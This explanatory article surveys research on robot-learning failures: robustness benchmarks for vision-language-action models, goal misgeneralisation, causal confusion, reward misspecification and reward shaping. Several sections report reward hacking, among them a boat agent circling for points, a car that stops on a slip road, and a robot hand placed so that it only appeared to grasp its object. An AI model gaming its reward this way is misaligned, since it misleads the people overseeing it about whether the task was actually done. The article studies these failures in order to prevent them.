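Even the successful runs became clumsier. On one suite, π0.5's successes took 22.5% longer after the camera moved and involved 37.8% more opening and closing of the gripper. In one successful run, the arm dropped the bowl and had to pick it up again. Higham and colleagues argue that success rates don't show this kind of deterioration.

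Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *LIBERO-MOR*, exposing seven models to 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, including blurred images, faulty joint readings and delayed commands. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed trials but 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. π0.5 did best, falling from 97% to 63%, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 95% to 57%. Hiding part of the image was the most harmful disturbance, and under it models kept on average a third of their original success rate.

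Chen and colleagues also added competing text to the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT then almost never succeeded, although it had handled paraphrases and typing errors fairly well. A model can therefore make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when its form is unfamiliar.

### Several changes at once

In a kitchen, several factors usually change at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on combinations of changes, using a retention score in which 100 means that a model did as well as it had without the disturbance and 0 means that it always failed. The average score was 16.5 when the tests disturbed only the arm's control, by changing its starting pose and adding noise to its movements. It fell to 8.5 when they also altered spatial factors such as the target's size and the camera height, and to 2.9 when they added visual changes such as a new background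 and a partly hidden image.

Xiao and colleagues chose these combinations because they lowered the success rates of two reference models the most without reducing both to zero. The last combination also contains eight separate disturbances, compared with two in the first, so the drop does not isolate the effect of mixing different types. In a cleaner comparison, Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials per pair, and found that success was generally lower than the separate effects would predict if they were independent.

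*VLA-GAUGE* also includes undisturbed tasks that are new to the models. Models averaged 33% on new examples of familiar kinds of task and 7% on unfamiliar kinds. SimpleVLA-RL, a model trained further by reinforcement learning, had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8% overall here. π0.5, which had much broader training, scored highest at 57%, and the next-best model scored 34%.

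Crowded scenes often combine several difficulties. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in simulated rooms: π₀, π₀-FAST, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero. Without further training for the rooms or tasks, the policies had to find objects behind or under other things, take objects out of drawers, grip a hot pan by its handle, or stack blocks in a workable order. A planning program with full knowledge of each scene could complete every task.

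No policy scored above 30% on any of the eight tasks. The highest score was DreamZero's 26.6% on gripping objects by the right part, and every policy scored zero on taking objects out of drawers. One task was nearly impossible for these policies because it required remembering which mug had covered a ball, and they have no memory of earlier images.

When five or more objects surrounded the target, the success rate was less than half the rate with no surrounding objects. Guru and colleagues examined a sample of the runs and found that almost all the extra failures in crowded scenes came from reaching for the wrong object. More precise instructions hardly helped. "Pick up the pan by the handle" worked about as well as "pick up the pan".

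The policies tended to succeed in the same scenes. Three of them succeeded together in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5 expected if their successes were independent. Guru and colleagues suspect a shared cause, since all five policies were trained on DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations. In a sample of DROID, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target. This explanation is plausible, but the overlap could also arise because some scenes are easier for any robot. A separate planning system succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy but still got much worse with clutter, so the training data may not be the whole problem.

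### Two cues that always occur together

A policy can rely on the wrong cue even when the reward is correct and the demonstrations are flawless. If the mug is always in the same spot during training, an arm that reaches for that spot scores as well as one that looks for the mug. Demonstrations with the mug always in that spot are also consistent with both policies. Training usually produces whichever policy the network learns more easily.

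The first clear demonstration that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal came from a video game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, against a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the final version of the work by Koch and colleagues mentioned earlier, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

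This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Here the reward was for the coin, as the designers intended, so a better reward formula would not have helped. Running right may have been easier to learn than seeking the coin because the direction applies at every step, while the coin brings a reward only once.

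The agent often touched the coin anyway because it lay on the route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

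A small amount of the right variety made a large difference. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. A rough calculation shows how little reward was at stake. Let p be the share of training levels with a moved coin and b the chance of hitting that coin by accident. Leaving aside discounting and deaths, an agent that always runs right earns on average

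10 × [1 − p(1 − b)]

With p = 0 this is 10, the same as a coin-seeking agent earns, so training has no difference to act on. With p = 0.02 and b = 0.5 it is 9.9. The coin-seeker's advantage is then only 1%, but training can act on it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, widened the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them throughout the level. Before this change, the training levels had varied in hazards and layout but not in coin position, the one difference that could separate the coin from the end of the level.

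Langosco and colleagues also tested other pairs of cues. In a maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the only choices were a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another maze, agents earned points for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys were worth nothing.

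### Brake lights and stopped cars

Policies trained to copy an expert have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, describes policies that rely on something that accompanies an expert's action rather than on its cause. In their best-known example, explained in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking in the next moment very well, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, nothing triggers it to start braking, because the light comes on only after the brake does.

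The real cause of the braking, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, also causes the dashboard light to turn on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats that hazard as a hidden common cause. A policy without access to the dashboard would have to learn from the road, so it might drive better with less information.

In driving, the mistake can leave a car permanently stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) examined the limits of learning to drive by copying. The policies did well by the standards of the time, including in places new to them, but a policy that received the car's speed as an input could stop and then fail to start again.

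Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer records ten frames a second. The car's speed is zero in all 300 frames, and the driver stays stopped in 299 of them and pulls away in one. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped" therefore matches the recording 99.7% of the time without using the colour of the light. A policy trained to imitate the recording, with no reward, can learn this rule. If it does, the car will stay stopped even after the light turns green, because the policy never accelerates from zero speed.

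Giving a policy a memory can introduce another misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that receive several recent images instead of one. The network can infer the previous action from these images, and since people's movements usually change slowly, repeating that action is nearly always a good prediction. The policy then keeps repeating its previous action when it should change.

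De Haan and colleagues proposed training a policy that can work with different subsets of its inputs, then letting it act to find out which subset leads to success. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. They saw causal confusion in natural imitation tasks but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones. The method in the copycat study needs no such trials, because it targets a cue that its designers already know is misleading.

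Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the stopped car and similar cases to feedback, in which the policy's own actions take it into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered, where its errors build up. The two explanations overlap, since the rule about zero speed causes harm only when the policy controls the speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups together the stopped car, the copycat policies and the models that ignore instructions. It notes that each has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to have an expert correct the policy while it acts, which is expensive.

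Learning a reward from people's judgments does not avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the reward was learned from people's preferences between pairs of runs. The learned reward still depended on incidental features, even with many comparisons.

### When more data helps

More varied data is the usual remedy for a misleading cue, but *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that pooling datasets may not provide the right variety. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each of which often has little internal variety and differs sharply from the others. Both properties encourage *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a cue that happens to predict the right answer in training.

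Suppose one laboratory films from the left and always picks up cups, while another films from the right and always pushes them. In the combined data, the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly, so a policy can ignore the instruction and still match every demonstration. If someone then puts the camera on the left and asks the robot to push the cup, it may pick the cup up. Doubling the recordings from each laboratory would not remove this shortcut, but having each laboratory record both tasks would, because the viewpoint would no longer predict the task.

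In benchmarks, training on more varied data can help much more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate with a changed camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%. They generated the additional runs with the same tools as the test, so the camera result may be somewhat inflated.

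Xiao and colleagues found that training data also needs to include combinations of disturbances. Training π0.5 further on combined disturbances raised its retention score by 31.8 points in held-out scenes. The LIBERO-Plus data, which varies one factor at a time, raised it by only 10.9 points despite containing more runs. The held-out set had just 11 scenes and used the same family of disturbances as the training data, so the result is better evidence about what data to collect than about how π0.5 would perform in a new kitchen. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes test performance in new places more directly, but they do not show which kind of variety mattered.

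In some cases no amount of data will help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a network component that receives as input part of the output it is supposed to produce. Copying that input solves the training problem exactly, however many demonstrations there are, so the designer has to change the inputs or the training objective.

### Losing the skill or losing the goal

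Langosco and colleagues define the difference between losing the skill and losing the goal by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability of the robot's movements if it were pursuing some goal, and the other is their probability if it were following an arbitrary rule with no goal. If the reward is low but pursuing a goal explains the movements better, the robot has lost the goal and not the skill. Researchers can calculate these probabilities in a very small simulated world, but for a real robot they have to judge from its behaviour.

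The arm that picks up alphabet soup when the instruction names tomato sauce has clearly kept its skill. The policies that gripped a hot pan in the wrong place had also kept theirs, since success roughly doubled when Guru and colleagues accepted a grip on any part of the object. But an arm that starts in an unfamiliar pose and never reaches the bowl has probably lost the skill.

The arm that closes on empty air is harder to classify. It might be reaching for the salad dressing in its usual place, or it might be replaying a movement with no goal. Moving the bottle slightly and watching whether the arm adjusts would help distinguish the two. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the arm mostly went to the old place.

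The distinction affects what a failure detector can catch. Lost skill often shows up as hesitation, erratic plans or a lack of progress. An arm that smoothly puts the wrong bottle in the basket may show none of these signs, so a detector has to compare the result with the instruction. General vision-language models are not yet reliable at this. Guru and colleagues showed four of them videos of robots picking up objects in crowded rooms and asked them to classify each run as a success or one of four types of failure. The best model averaged 52% correct, and the models often labelled successful runs as failed grasps.

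## How a reward that fits one setting misleads in another

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though its reward was correct. The mug arm has the opposite problem when someone moves the shelf. It still delivers mugs to g, as its reward specifies, but nobody wants them there any more.

A designer who tries to avoid this by rewarding only the outcome people want, an unbroken mug on the shelf, will often find that outcome too rare to learn from. If an untrained arm shelved a mug by chance once in a million attempts, and each attempt took a minute, it would work for almost two years on average before its first reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, describes a real case from the computer game NetHack. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives an agent nothing usable.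 Other goals are too hard to measure. For example, no sensor can detect whether people will find the mug where they expect it.

Designers write a proxy reward. In an example that Dharna and colleagues use, a household robot earns points for movements that bring a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Suppose that every mug in training is empty. The quickest route to the sink may involve tipping the mug on its side, which does no harm. If the owner then leaves a mug half full of coffee, the robot spills it on the floor and still earns full reward.

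Preventing the spills would have required both a penalty for spilling and full mugs in training. The penalty alone would have had no effect because no mug in training could spill, and adding only full mugs would not have helped because the reward did not penalize spilling. The narrow training therefore contributed to the failure as much as the reward did.

### The same formula in two layouts

In other cases the reward alone causes the problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small simulated world. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The agent's goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward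 function assigns one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. This works if the food and water are close together, but if they are far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry. By a rough calculation, staying by the water gives slightly under 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, repeated trips to eat and back to drink average about 0.7 per step. If it is nine steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty before it arrives, and the average falls to about 0.4.

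That agent is stuck, and more training in the larger layout would not free it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a similar result in simulated traffic, where a learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down.

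Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 28, the average speed is 28. If it stops, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6, so a reward based on average speed favours stopping. With 20 cars waiting, holding them all back would cut the average to 15, and the same reward would favour merging.

In *reward hacking*, a policy earns a high proxy reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies by giving a term the wrong weight, substituting a different measure or measuring only part of the system. Five of the nine led to policies that did worse by the true reward. They chose the flaws deliberately, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail. The difference between small and large networks is more worrying, because a designer could test a proxy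 with a small network, see nothing wrong, and discover the problem only after training a more capable one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers cannot foresee every setting, a robot could take into account that its reward was written with only some settings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, and sets a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. A robot that maximises the reward as written may go straight across the lava.

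In the simplest version, the total reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts the cells of each type along the route and w holds their weights. The method takes the written weights and works out which routes they produce on the training map. Let φ̃ be the average cell counts on those routes. It then assumes that the designer chose these weights because they led to good routes on that map. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer would write w̃ is

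P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the written ones.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero. Lava's true weight could be −10, 0 or 10 without changing the product w·φ̃. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava's true weight, even if it assigns lava a number. It does give evidence about grass, because a different weight for grass would have led to different routes on the training map.

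The robot still has to choose a route without knowing the weight for lava. Suppose the method draws three possible weights, −5, 0 and 5, and the direct route crosses two lava cells while a detour loses one point. The average weight is 0, so a robot that planned by the average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing the lava could lose 10 points, so the robot takes the detour.

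This kept the robot off the lava in the simple version. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell and no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer had defined the reward directly on those numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In one variant, a robot that is very uncertain about the reward tries to stay where it is, so it gets stuck. The researchers expected that the robot would eventually use its uncertainty to decide when to question the designer.

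The moved shelf would probably call for such a question. In the training kitchen, "put the mug at g" and "put the mug on the shelf" lead to the same behaviour, so the method would treat both as plausible. After the shelf moves, no position satisfies both. The grid robot had an easier choice in a related test. Two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about some new cells, but the robot could go to a target on which they still agreed.

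### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for whether a proxy could ever mislead. Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

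So a change that raises the proxy return can lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value to the owner and a written reward, and the robot's total is the sum over the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written reward | Hackable? | Where the rankings reverse |
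|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic earns 1 and the other two rooms 0, but they are worth 1 and 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom earn 2 and the kitchen 1, but they are worth 2.5 and 3 |

Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is harmless in the top row. The robot may never clean it, but no increase in the written reward makes the house worse overall. If the reward leaves out two rooms, an increase can make the house worse overall, because those two rooms together are worth more than the one that remains.

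The last two rows have the same written reward and differ only in how much the owner cares about the kitchen. The reward in the top row would fail in the same way after a dinner party. If the kitchen becomes worth 3 to the owner, the robot still earns more for the attic, which is worth 1. A designer therefore can't certify a reward formula once and rely on it in every household.

The table also covers only policies that always or never clean a given room. If the robot can act at random, even the top row becomes hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the written reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but lower on the true reward, 0.6 to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are always hackable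 unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the definition only requires that a bad pair of policies exist somewhere, and training may never come near it. But it does mean that a simplified reward is not automatically safe.

### Bonuses that reward going in circles

A common kind of proxy, called *reward shaping*, keeps the true reward and adds bonuses for progress. This can go wrong, as Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

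The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with an agent moving along a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back. It can then step forward and back forever, gaining 1 point each time.

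Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. With γ = 1, the bonuses round a loop that starts and ends at s₀ add up to

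[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In Klassen's example, if the potential rises by 3 at each position, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 4. The two steps together lose 2 points, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

When γ is below 1, the terms in a single loop no longer cancel exactly. But if the potential is bounded, the discounted bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀) whichever route the agent takes. Circling therefore earns no more bonus than any other route, and the optimal policies stay the same. This holds whatever the dynamics are, so it still holds with a heavier mug or a worn joint. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that no other added bonus preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics.

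The guarantee covers only the bonus. If the original reward pays for a mug at a point in mid-air, a well-chosen potential helps the arm learn to drop mugs there sooner. If the reward is right but the potential measures distance to the old shelf, the best policy is still correct, but the bonus guides the learner in the wrong direction. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, such bonuses have the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is, which can help or hinder learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the bonus's usefulness also depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

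An agent can also get stuck in a loop when it can collect the same points repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the score included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, but still scored about 20% higher than human players. The same reward would probably have taught it to race if the targets had been placed elsewhere.

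Sometimes a misleading reward can be fixed by scoring only the best moment of a run instead of adding up points at every step. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated pedestrian to expose faults in a factory robot's controller by provoking collisions. In one version, the pedestrian earned up to 1 point per step for being close to the moving robot and 100 to 200 for a collision. This version was prone to reward hacking, since the pedestrian could collect points by lingering near the robot. In another version, it received only its highest score from the run, given once at the end, so lingering added nothing. That version found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 test configurations, compared with 19 for the version that added up the points.

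### Walking rewards and the algorithms they suit

Rewards for walking robots usually combine many terms. A typical reward adds points for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and subtracts points for bouncing, tilting, high motor torque, jerky commands and knees that touch the ground. The designer adjusts the weight of each term until the gait looks right.

Those weights can suit one kind of ground and not another. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for walking at the commanded speed and 0.02 for standing still, with a torque penalty of 0.3 for walking and 0.03 for standing. On flat ground, walking earns a net 0.7 and standing −0.01. On a steep slope with a heavy load, the motors might need twice the torque for both. If the penalty grows with the square of torque, it quadruples, so walking earns −0.2 and standing −0.1. A robot trained on that slope would learn to stand still.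 This problem arises only if training includes the slope, because the robot doesn't use the reward formula after training.

Even short formulas take work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward for making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip:

backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward movement)

It took the researchers two hours to write, and the flip was less elegant than one learned from people's judgments.

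Most designers find their weights by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward that way. Such a reward can end up fitted to the learning algorithm as well as the task. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained agents in the food-and-water world with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the algorithm, such as the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order.

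Changing the algorithm itself had similar effects in most comparisons among 107 rewards. One reward did very well with the algorithm DDQN but almost never produced a fed agent with A2C. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

Booth and colleagues studied only one small grid world, so these figures may not apply to a walking robot whose reward has a dozen terms, but the participants' mistakes seem likely to recur there. Most participants scored each situation by how good it was in itself, and fewer than a third mentioned that the agent would add those scores up over time. A modest reward for being "only hungry" looks sensible on its own but can mislead an agent that collects it at every step. In addition, 97% of participants added bonuses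 for intermediate steps, although the available algorithms could learn the task without them.

### A claw that only seemed to hold something

Because reward formulas are so hard to get right, a person could judge the results instead. In the OpenAI experiments, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to those choices and trained the agent to maximise it. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach the agent the backflip.

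In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The person saw the scene from a single viewpoint, which made depth hard to judge. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

The reward depended on what the picture showed, and from that camera a real grasp and a false one looked alike. The person knew what a grasp was, so a clearer statement of the goal would not have helped. The white lines fixed the problem for that scene, but a different camera or object could make another failure look like success, and someone would have to notice it before it could be fixed.

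### Language models that write the reward

Trial and error is slow for people, but a computer can do it in bulk. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as program code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, such as fingertip positions. It wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy with each and scored the results. The system then gave GPT-4 the best candidate and a summary of how each term had behaved during training, and asked for improvements. Five rounds from each of five fresh starts produced 400 candidates per task.

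Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. In a separate demonstration, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through Eureka's rewards and a staged training programme.

The comparison favoured the human rewards because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit them, but it also favoured Eureka, which chose each reward by how well it worked in training with that same algorithm. Choosing rewards this way led to overfitting in the food-and-water world, and the experiments do not show how the rewards would do with a different algorithm.

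Eureka also needs a score that measures how well each policy did the task. It helps when success is easy to measure but too rare to learn from, but not when nobody can define success, because the search will exploit a flawed score as readily as a policy exploits a flawed reward.

Whether a reward written in code still works in a new scene depends on its variables. If the code measures the distance from the fingertips to the object, the reward still applies when someone moves the object. If the owner wants a different result, the system needs a new description, a new score and another search. Outside a simulator, the robot also has to estimate those variables from its cameras, and the code calculates the reward from those estimates even when they are wrong.

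*DrEureka* (2024) applies the approach to physical robots. A language model writes the reward and also chooses how widely the simulator varies its physics during training (domain randomisation). The researchers compared its designs with two human-designed set-ups, then used it to train a four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no human-designed set-up. Varied physics can prepare the policy for a softer ball or a slipperier floor, but it does not change which behaviour the reward favours.

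### Models that watch the robot

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, offer a more direct way to handle the moved shelf because they don't need coordinates. Given a video of the arm and the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", such a model could give a low score to releasing the mug in mid-air, wherever the shelf is.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 such models as judges. The models rated robots' progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 recordings of physical robots of 14 types, for which people had checked the correct scores. No model did well on all the tasks, and Lee and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough to supply rewards in every setting.

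Part of the difficulty is that robot datasets contain mostly successes. Lee and colleagues created failures from these by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. A recording of a robot putting a carrot on a plate becomes a failure if the instruction says to put it in a pot. Neither method produces footage of a dropped carrot or a gripper missing its object, but the training data also included real runs from RoboArena, many of which had failed. Two fairly small models trained on this collection ranked first and fourth of the 22 models, ahead of much larger ones.

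Accuracy matters because the policy also learns from the judge's mistakes. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with judges of varying quality, and the more accurate judges produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Judges that rated progress were also more useful than judges that only classified runs as successes or failures. On a physical robot, their larger model produced better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people still worked best.

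These results are weaker evidence about new scenes than they might seem. The judges in the simulated experiment had mostly trained on videos of the same three tasks. The broader test shows that a judge can work across many robots and rooms, but that its accuracy varies by task. Crowded rooms are probably among the harder cases, since Guru and colleagues found that general vision-language models often misjudged runs there. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to earn good ones without completing the task, as the claw did.

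Other groups are working on the same problem. *Large Reward Models* (2026) presents one such system and cites at least seven more from 2025 and 2026, besides RoboReward. They include Robometer, which learns by comparing runs, and Robo-Dopamine, which rates progress during high-precision work. Rating progress during a run could matter for stuck robots, because Lee and colleagues' judge gives one score for the whole run. That score is useful for later training but comes too late for an arm that has already spent a minute closing on nothing.

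Since any judge will make mistakes, a system could rely on it less where it is likely to be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when several learned estimates of an action's value disagree, or when annotators give it different scores. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, and Singha reports better behaviour from simulated walking robots. The annotators were simulated too, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where people or estimates disagree most. In the claw experiment, the viewers all had the same camera angle, so even a larger group would probably have agreed, wrongly, that the robot was holding the object.

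## Why a policy that was optimal in training repeats the same mistake

A robot can repeat a failed move even when its reward is right for every setting. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this happens partly because a policy that makes no mistakes in training never has to learn what to do after one.

The paper's opening example is an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo it visits. Looking through the windows of the enclosures works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can also read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. With enough practice in a limited set of zoos, it learns to read all of their maps correctly, so following the map is the best strategy in training. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads only 85% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows,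 even though that strategy always did worse than following the map in training.

### Guessing the same label twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea with pictures of clothing. An agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten types of garment it shows. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing from the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on new ones.

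The trained agent either named a new picture correctly on its first guess or gave the same wrong answer at every step. Its policy chose a label from the picture alone, and the picture does not change after a wrong guess. The training data included the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so a lack of experience with errors did not cause the repetition. In those data, the best guess for a given picture was always the same, however many wrong guesses came before it, so an optimal policy never needed to change its answer.

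Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 80% of new pictures. Its average score then depends on what it does after an error:

| After a wrong guess, the agent | Points lost on a picture it first gets wrong | Average score on new pictures | Average score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same label | 20 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Picks any of the ten labels at random | About 8.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Picks a label it has not tried | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |

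The last row assumes that the nine remaining labels are equally likely, so the agent makes four more wrong guesses on average after the first. All three strategies score 0 in training, where the first guess is always right, so the training score doesn't favor any of them. Both alternatives also beat the trained policy on new pictures in the actual experiment.

Even the random strategy needs a little memory, since the agent has to know that it has already failed once. The best policy without memory picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely that label is to be right. In this example, it would pick the most likely label only 40% of the time. It would often get easy pictures wrong, so by a rough calculation it would score about −3.3, only slightly better than repeating the same guess.

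### Treating ignorance as something hidden

Ghosh and colleagues generalise the guessing game by treating what the robot does not know as a hidden part of the world. Their construction has four steps:

1. After training on data D, many possible worlds remain consistent with what the robot has seen. In the guessing game, each world M is a different rule for labelling the new pictures.
2. Each world has a probability, P(M | D), given the training data.
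3. At the start of an episode, chance selects one world according to these probabilities, and that world stays the same until the episode ends.
4. The robot observes the state s, such as the picture, but not which world it is in.

The result is an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only part of the state. "Epistemic" means that the missing part comes from the robot's limited knowledge. The full state is the pair (M, s), although the robot sees only s. A policy's score is its average return over the possible worlds:

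J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The paper's Proposition 5.1 states that this score equals the policy's expected test return in the actual world M, if the initial assumptions about which worlds are likely were correct. The policy with the highest J_po is therefore the best choice given the training data. It usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about M. For instance, each wrong guess rules out every world in which that label was correct.

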